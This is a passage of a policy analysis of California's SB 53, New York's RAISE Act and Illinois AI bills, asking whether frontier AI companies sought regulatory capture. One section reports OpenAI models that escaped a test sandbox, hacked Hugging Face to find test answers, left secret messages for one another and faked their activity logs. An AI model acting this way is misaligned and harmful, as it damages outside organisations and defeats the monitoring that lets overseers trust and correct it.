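OpenAI's position changed much more over the following year. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that, with Congress deadlocked, Lehane turned to lobbying for state laws. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

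The accident gave OpenAI a good public-interest reason for the request, but the company also had a commercial one. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay to its research. It would benefit if the law made its competitors bear the same expense. Darren Kimura, whose company specializes in AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. The rules would affect start-ups mainly if California extended the requirements to them. Under the existing revenue threshold, most of the cost would fall on OpenAI's large competitors, including Anthropic.

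## Whom SB 53 burdens and whether it locks in existing practice

On 14 October 2025, 15 days after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The charge that Anthropic was principally responsible is weak for SB 53, since advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it only days before the final votes. Whether the law damages start-ups depends on what it requires and which companies it covers.

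### Anthropic's answers to Sacks

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. The comparison is slightly generous to SB 53, because food labels follow a set format, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Clark also wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had been applied to nuclear power. He was openly giving one of the commercial reasons for backing a mild law, which is that it may prevent stricter regulation later.

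A week after the accusation, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had "proposed an early version" of this exemption. In July 2025 Anthropic had published a proposal for a national transparency law that suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, and the Assembly committee put the same figure into SB 53 that month. That threshold would have covered more young companies than the final law does, but a developer trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt any of them. The exemption is therefore stronger evidence in Anthropic's favor than if legislators had come up with it themselves.

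Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This is less convincing, because a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and a company can want its competitors to fail even if it wants the start-ups that build software on its models to thrive.

Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, summarizes it as the claim that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. That addresses the complaint about start-ups, but not the possibility that Anthropic wants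 to burden OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which are also frontier companies. Such proposals would slow Anthropic too, so whether a given rule helps it against these rivals depends largely on which company the rule slows most.

Sacks then warned of a "DMV for AI", where new models would queue for testing and approval as drivers do at the state offices that issue licenses. Such queues can protect established companies, as the FDA's backlog of new tobacco products probably did. SB 53 creates no queue because it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them closely. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

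### What smaller developers must do

Amodei's description of the exemption is not quite right. The full text of the statute, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places several duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue:

| Duty | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
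| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report on each new model | Seven basic facts | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same |
| Risks from models used inside the company | None | Send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
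| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Also banned if they concern compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging, and yearly or posted notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

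Amodei exaggerated the exemption for smaller developers, but not by much in practice. The seven basic facts include the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, and a start-up could compile them in an afternoon. Incident reporting takes more effort, because somebody has to watch for incidents. The attorney general can't fine a smaller developer under the act, so one that ignored these duties would mainly risk its reputation, although an employee it punished for whistleblowing could sue.

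Few start-ups will have even these duties. On the most natural reading of the definition, a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations to become a frontier developer, so one that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not qualify. A well-funded start-up might train a frontier model before earning much. It would then have light duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, but its revenue could reach that level quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate (its current pace projected over a full year) rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, according to Amodei.

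Brookings reports a concern that the thresholds encourage companies to stay just below the computing limit or reorganize to stay below the revenue limit. Reorganizing would be difficult because the statute counts the combined revenue of a developer and all its affiliates. xAI, which merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, must therefore count X's revenue as well as its own.

Staying under the computing limit is more realistic, because a developer that trains efficiently might release a very capable model and owe no report on it. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the limit. Brookings wrote that no existing model did, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that the law already covered five to eight companies. Legislators seem to have expected this problem, since they asked the Department of Technology to favor definitions that outsiders can verify.

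### Which large developers had to change most

The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but it added that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Their records before the law bear this out:

| Company | Safety framework | Safety reports on models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Detailed reports on its major models |
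| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Detailed reports on most major models, but none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after opening the model to users |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A short account of dangerous capabilities with Llama 4 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version that August | Launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August |

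xAI probably had to change most, and Meta next. Google mainly had to be punctual, because the law requires the report by the day of release. Anthropic and OpenAI had the least to do. SB 53 therefore fell a little harder on some of Anthropic's rivals than on Anthropic, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict, but it spared OpenAI, one of the competitors Anthropic would most like to beat. And xAI published its missing documents before the legislature passed the bill. For xAI the law may have done more to prevent backsliding than to impose new work.

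Some duties were new to all five, such as reporting incidents to California and sending it summaries of the risks from models used internally. Legislators kept the burden fairly light. A developer can propose its own schedule for the summaries. It can also use an existing system card, the technical report that many developers publish with a new model, as its transparency report. The developer may redact trade secrets if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

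### How the penalties and costs compare with revenue

A federal executive order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The burden looks small compared with the revenue of the companies it falls on. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $65 billion in August 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about eight minutes. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would need about 17.5 hours. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost a company more than the fine.

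Companies don't have to disclose what they spend on compliance, so outsiders can only guess. If a developer employed 40 people at $500,000 each to work only on SB 53 compliance, it would spend $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of $65 billion in annual revenue and 4 percent of $500 million, the law's revenue threshold. A company near the threshold could surely manage with a smaller team, and even 4 percent, though unwelcome, would be unlikely to drive it out of the market. Competitors usually gain from a fixed cost only when it forces a company out.

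Safety work can cost much more than paperwork. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its model training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. SB 53 did not require the pause. It could impose costs of that size only on a developer that had promised such a step in its own framework, and each developer decides what to promise.

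### A framework that its author can rewrite

SB 53 does little to lock in existing practice, although both critics and supporters describe it as locking that practice in. A large frontier developer must follow the current version of its framework, which has to cover ten topics. But the developer can change what it promises on any of them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public may therefore learn about a change only after it is made, and no official has to find the justification persuasive.

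Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons. The developer breaks the law if it skips the test while that promise is in place, but it may skip the test legally if it first deletes the promise, publishes the new text and explains that its own staff can do the job. It still can't operate without a framework or mislead people about whether it follows the one it has.

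Companies have used their freedom to revise their safety policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic issued a third version in February 2026. That summer, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when they approached certain danger levels. Some of the other companies' changes may predate the law.

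SB 53 may not have obliged Anthropic to justify revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 the company had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law, and it kept the policy as a voluntary commitment. So a developer can keep its most ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

These retreats complicate the public-interest reading. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly because it feared that competition would lead developers to cut back their safety programs, but it then loosened one of its own central promises while the law was in force. A sincere company might do this if it thought that pausing alone would only give less careful rivals the lead, but a company that had never intended to pause would do the same, so the revision is little evidence of motive. It does show that SB 53 was too weak to prevent the kind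 of cutback Anthropic said it feared.

The theory that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals is no more convincing. A law would have to set a minimum standard to make Meta or xAI spend as much on safety work as Anthropic does, and SB 53 lets both companies write a framework that is inexpensive to follow. The law's main competitive effect is to stop a rival from going back to publishing nothing.

The law might also make frameworks vaguer. Developers can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to make fewer precise ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.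 If ambiguity is a good defense, developers have a reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks must be as a choice that California had to make, along with which companies the law should cover.

### The incident the law did not catch

The largest test of SB 53 so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. KQED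 reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The statute recognizes four types of critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and a catastrophe counts only once it has caused harm. Nobody was hurt, so the hack could have qualified only as deception, where a model misleads its developer to defeat monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

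The law excludes deception only during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED describes the exclusion too broadly when it writes that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that some of the AI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs look a lot like an attempt to defeat monitoring. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their findings in late August, and the office might have reached a different answer if it had seen them.

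Legislators had made the reporting duty easier to escape with one of the September 2025 amendments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee attributed the amendments as a group to the opposition's concerns. Together, the amendment and the hack strengthen the case that corrosive capture affected SB 53, because the state would have wanted to know about the hack but had no clear right to be told. They still don't prove it, because the committee didn't identify who asked for that amendment or show that the earlier wording would have covered the hack.

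OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily and gave METR and Redwood access on terms it set. The researchers could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to judge how well the company had handled the incident. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

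### Whether anyone is complying

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check that a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in 2025 that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

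SB 53 protects so few whistleblowers that relying on them is risky. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation of SB 53. But that engineer lacks protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Many of the worrying things an engineer might notice could be of this kind, since SB 53 allows developers to do nearly anything their frameworks don't forbid.

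Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. The reporting threshold needn't be an obstacle, because a developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. Bonta could therefore examine what OpenAI had promised about containing models during tests. According to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

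The first official figures should appear in 2027. From 1 January that year, the emergency services office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low incident count would be hard to interpret, since it could result from safe models, a narrow definition of an incident or companies not reporting incidents.

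### The capture arguments that remain

SB 53 doesn't clearly favor closed models such as Anthropic's over models with released weights, whose developers Sacks and other critics worry about most. Releasing weights counts as deploying a model, so it requires a transparency report like any other release. A company such as Meta may also find it harder to describe convincing protections, because users can strip them out of a downloaded model. On the other hand, a developer's framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights. Developers must also report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but they will rarely discover incidents on computers they don't control. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, which could describe a mild rule or a severe one.

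The movement of people between the state, its advisers and the companies is another reason for suspicion. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the governor's expert group, later helped write the Carnegie Endowment's advice on carrying out the law, and has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One of his Carnegie co-writers has joined the state emergency office that receives the incident reports. Few people understand this subject, so some movement is inevitable, and a later job doesn't show that Cuéllar favored Anthropic in 2025. The group he helped lead supported outside assessments, which would have added to the burden on Anthropic as well as its rivals.

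A more substantial argument is that the thresholds could eventually cover many more companies, even if nobody amends the law. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, projects that a growing number of models will exceed any fixed computing threshold. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's thresholds are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature may adopt them.

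On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 and lower its computing threshold to 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028. If the stricter duties reached the developers of all these models, Sacks's complaint about start-ups would be far more plausible than it is under SB 53. But Mowshowitz, who criticized Newsom's veto under the name thezvi, argues in *RTFB* (2026), his review of the bill, that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

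AB 1 would also go beyond SB 53 by stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that it would also toughen enforcement and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. The bill follows recommendations that Newsom released in November. The Governor of California's office proposed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them set their own, and require independent testing from training through deployment. Newsom had also recently signed bills that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the recommendations in January, according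 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A separate bill from Bonta and a state senator would go further by imposing what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" on AI development.

A first law can set a low standard that other states copy, and New York and Illinois did borrow most of SB 53's text. California legislators are instead building on it. If Anthropic backed SB 53 to prevent stricter rules, the plan worked for little more than 14 months before AB 1 arrived. Anthropic may still have had that motive, since nobody there in 2025 could have counted on a rival's models hacking another company. Mowshowitz reports that several OpenAI employees and a Google DeepMind researcher have welcomed AB 1, but they were speaking for themselves.

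## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign money around it

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI later endorsed the result, but its president helped fund a campaign against Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Anthropic's executives and employees gave money to the other side.

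### From a safety duty to a disclosure duty

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both chambers passed would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place. It would also have banned them from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The final text, also published by the New York State Senate, has neither rule.

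| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Records that let outsiders repeat the safety tests | Yes | No |
| State access to the safety document with few redactions | Yes | No |
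| Report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Not mentioned |

Under the parts of the bill that survived, large developers must publish a safety document, review it every year and avoid misleading statements about it, and only the attorney general can sue them for violating the act.

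The new threshold helps well-funded start-ups. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a company that had spent $200 million on training and earned almost nothing, but the final law gives such a company only light duties, much as California's does. Legislators also dropped the June bill's rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model using the output of a larger one. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

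New York kept the RAISE Act's deadline for reporting incidents but replaced the June bill's definition of an incident with California's narrower one. Under the June bill, a developer had to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or a serious failure of its controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which a California official said fell below that state's threshold, would have been much more likely to qualify under the June bill.

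The final law also includes requirements that California's does not. Large developers must file a statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services every two years, and a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Large developers must also fund the office in "pro rata shares", though the law doesn't specify how to calculate them. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a negligible share for OpenAI or Google.

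### The audit that disappeared before the vote

Summaries of the RAISE Act may lead readers to believe that it requires an outside audit. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote that a qualified third party would need to review companies' safety plans. The National Law Review similarly describes a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

An earlier draft from the New York State Senate would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with redactions. Neither requirement is in the bill that passed or in the final law, and the draft is probably where the confusion about them began. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the June vote, so Hochul could not have negotiated it out of the bill afterward. MultiState confirms that New York dropped the requirement.

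As in California, a large developer only has to disclose how it uses outside evaluators. The new office can write further rules, but the act's reference to extra "reporting or publication requirements" would be a weak legal basis for compulsory audits.

### Why a matching law is easier to accept

Before the alignment, opponents attacked the bill for what it required and for coming from a state. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, written while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, reports critics' warnings that the bill could slow innovation and fracture national policy. Andreessen Horowitz had made the second objection on constitutional grounds. When Hochul signed the act, its sponsors accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill it or water it down, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The text did get weaker, though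 the sponsors had an interest in making their victory sound hard-won.

OpenAI later endorsed the matching state laws. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported new transparency laws in several states, but that transparency alone was no longer enough.

OpenAI had asked California in 2025 to accept other commitments in place of state duties. Its later support for New York's law may reflect the cost of complying with differing state laws rather than a change of view. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year to comply with California's law. If each matching law adds $100,000, complying in ten states costs $5.9 million a year. If each state writes its own rules and each additional law adds $2 million, the total is $23 million. A developer that lost the argument in California should therefore prefer copies of that law to different ones, even if it would have preferred no law at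 all. The realistic alternative in New York was also the June bill, which had already passed and was much worse for developers.

For the same reason, a developer's support for the final RAISE Act is poor evidence that it planned to burden competitors. Google, Meta and xAI also had to comply with California's law, so a near-copy in New York raised their compliance costs little more than it raised Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

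### Who paid for the campaign against Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Investors and technology executives launched it in August 2025 to support politicians friendly to AI. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows $50.3 million in receipts by the end of 2025:

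- Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.
- The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Nearly all the rest was bank interest. The group claimed a much larger total of $125 million by the end of the year, according to a news article on Rep. Lieu's office website. The difference may be pledges or gifts to related organizations. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had each doubled their contributions to $25 million, together two-thirds of the $75.5 million recorded in Transformer's *Leading the Future*.

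The filing lists a personal gift from OpenAI's president but none from OpenAI itself. Yet news reports often describe the race as OpenAI against Anthropic, and The Information calls Leading the Future a creation of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president may have been acting for the company, for his own financial interest or out of conviction.

Leading the Future opposed Bores through an affiliate called Think Big, which received $24.5 million of its $25 million from the parent group. Transformer's *Think Big*, which compiles FEC data, shows that the affiliate spent $8.16 million against him, or 43 percent of its spending on candidates. It supported the other 16 candidates listed, spending at most $1.43 million on any one of them.

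The filings show less about where the money ended up. Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had complained to the FEC about Think Big and a sister committee. The group alleged that the committees hid the final recipients by sending over 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

### How the race went

Bores's opponents spent first, but his supporters eventually spent more than twice as much. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) gives the February figures below. The later figures come from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026).

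| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| After the 23 June primary | $8.15 million | $19.3 million |

Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the Democratic primary with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, a margin of about 5,000 votes. The advertising may have changed the result, but nobody can show that it did. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that observers had expected Lasher to win and that he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

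### Why spend $8 million over a cheap law?

Compliance costs can't explain the campaign against Bores. Most of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in fall below the law's thresholds. The firm's partners may have worried on OpenAI's behalf, since Brown and colleagues describe the group's backers as investors in it, but OpenAI already had to publish nearly the same documents in California. Defeating Bores would not have repealed the act either. Think Big spent at least $7 million against him after 19 February, two months after Hochul had signed the act.

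The donors had a better reason to fear what Bores might do next. He had sponsored the June bill, which included a ban on risky releases and $30 million fines, and in Congress he could have argued for a similar national law. Such a ban could hold up a model that had been very expensive to train. If the donors thought that spending $8.16 million would lower the chance of such a law by one percentage point, the spending would pay for itself as long as the law would have cost them more than $816 million. A law that can block a major release could conceivably cost them that much, but a law that requires reports could not.

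They may also have wanted to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". He took Leading the Future's message to be that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same argument and gave it as a reason to help him. It also complained that the attack ads avoided AI safety, where Leading the Future's position was unpopular, and criticized his former job at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, had co-founded Palantir. If the aim was to warn legislators, the ads didn't have to persuade voters about AI, and $8 million looks less extravagant if it could influence every state legislature considering a bill.

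The explanation closest to Leading the Future's own account is that it dislikes state rules in general. It says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Common Dreams reported that Think Big called Bores's legislation "ideological and politically motivated". However, a group that objected only to state rules might have been glad to see Bores leave Albany for Washington. Leading the Future's opposition to him makes more sense if it also feared strict federal rules, or expected him to vote against a federal law displacing the state ones.

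Leading the Future's donor list fits the theory of raising rivals' costs poorly. In the bidding model of Salop and colleagues, the companies that a rule burdens pay to stop it. Meta and xAI probably had to change more than OpenAI to comply with these laws, but neither is on the list. Meta does have its own political committee. Investors supplied most of the money, and they seem to have been defending either a view of how government should treat the whole industry or the value of all their holdings in it.

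### The money on Bores's side

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards and doesn't have to name its donors. It gave another $20 million on 21 July, four weeks after the primary. Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election, so Bores's $19.3 million did not simply come from Anthropic. Restricted gifts can still help a campaign indirectly, because an organization whose education budget is covered can spend other donations on politics. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift made up a quarter of the total.

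People connected to Anthropic gave to the campaign more directly. Dario Amodei contributed $1 million to Public First, a super PAC tied to the nonprofit, and five other employees gave more than $2 million in total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of the committees that supported Bores. Employees also gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, another pro-Bores committee, and $263,000 to his own campaign, according to Transformer. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

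The RAISE Act doesn't explain this spending any better, since it was already law and required little of Anthropic. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. The order of events in the race supports that defensive account. But Kovacevich traces the conflict back further and argues that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws.

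The $40 million is also weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. At its August revenue run rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about five and a half hours. In return, it may gain a reputation for responsibility, allies in Congress and perhaps rules that slow its competitors more than itself. In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for rules that would bind it too, including independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. That counts in its favor, but a company confident of passing the tests might ask for the same rules.

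Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given money. These smaller donors are harder to suspect of a commercial motive, because they had nothing obvious to gain from raising their own employers' costs.

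## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and an audit law

Illinois legislators considered three frontier AI bills in the first half of 2026. OpenAI first backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which combined disclosure with child-safety duties. By mid-May both companies had endorsed SB 315, which became law on 6 July and is the first in the country to require yearly compliance audits of AI developers.

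### How the liability shield would have worked

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February. Under the bill, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the company would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

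Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons but misses a danger that a competent tester would have found, and someone then uses the model to kill 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, if the developer had met the publication conditions, the families would have had to prove that it acted intentionally or recklessly, which roughly means that it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The shield would not have applied if the same mistake had killed or injured only 60 people, so the developer would have been safer from lawsuits after the larger disaster.

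The publication conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and protections, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could also qualify by complying with a similar law in another state, so a company that already obeyed California's SB 53 would probably have received immunity in Illinois without writing a new document.

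Legal scholars objected mainly to the words "intentionally or recklessly". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anat Lior of Drexel University, who said the bill's supporters were "setting the bar very low". Lior said a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the activity is highly dangerous. For example, a firm that blasts rock with explosives may have to pay for the damage even if it was careful. Courts may never treat AI development as that kind of activity, but SB 3444 required less than even the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

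### Immunity as a private gain

The shield would have benefited every developer above the threshold at the expense of accident victims, whereas a company that raises its rivals' costs profits at the rivals' expense. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm earns about 822 if expected damages add 4 to each firm's unit cost, and 900 if those damages are removed. Neither firm has a reason to spend money stopping such a bill, so the opposition has to come from the people who would bear the losses, who don't know in advance that they will be harmed.

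The shield could also have reduced spending on safety. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident faces expected damages of $20 million a year if it is liable. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save it $10 million in expected damages, so it would take the precaution. With the shield, it could drop the precaution and pay no damages, leaving it $15 million a year better off. The expected harm to the public would double from $10 million to $20 million a year. A court might find that decision reckless, but the victims would have to prove it.

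An Illinois statute would mostly have affected claims under Illinois law, and people harmed elsewhere could probably have sued under their own states' laws. The shield would have been worth much more to developers if other states had copied it.

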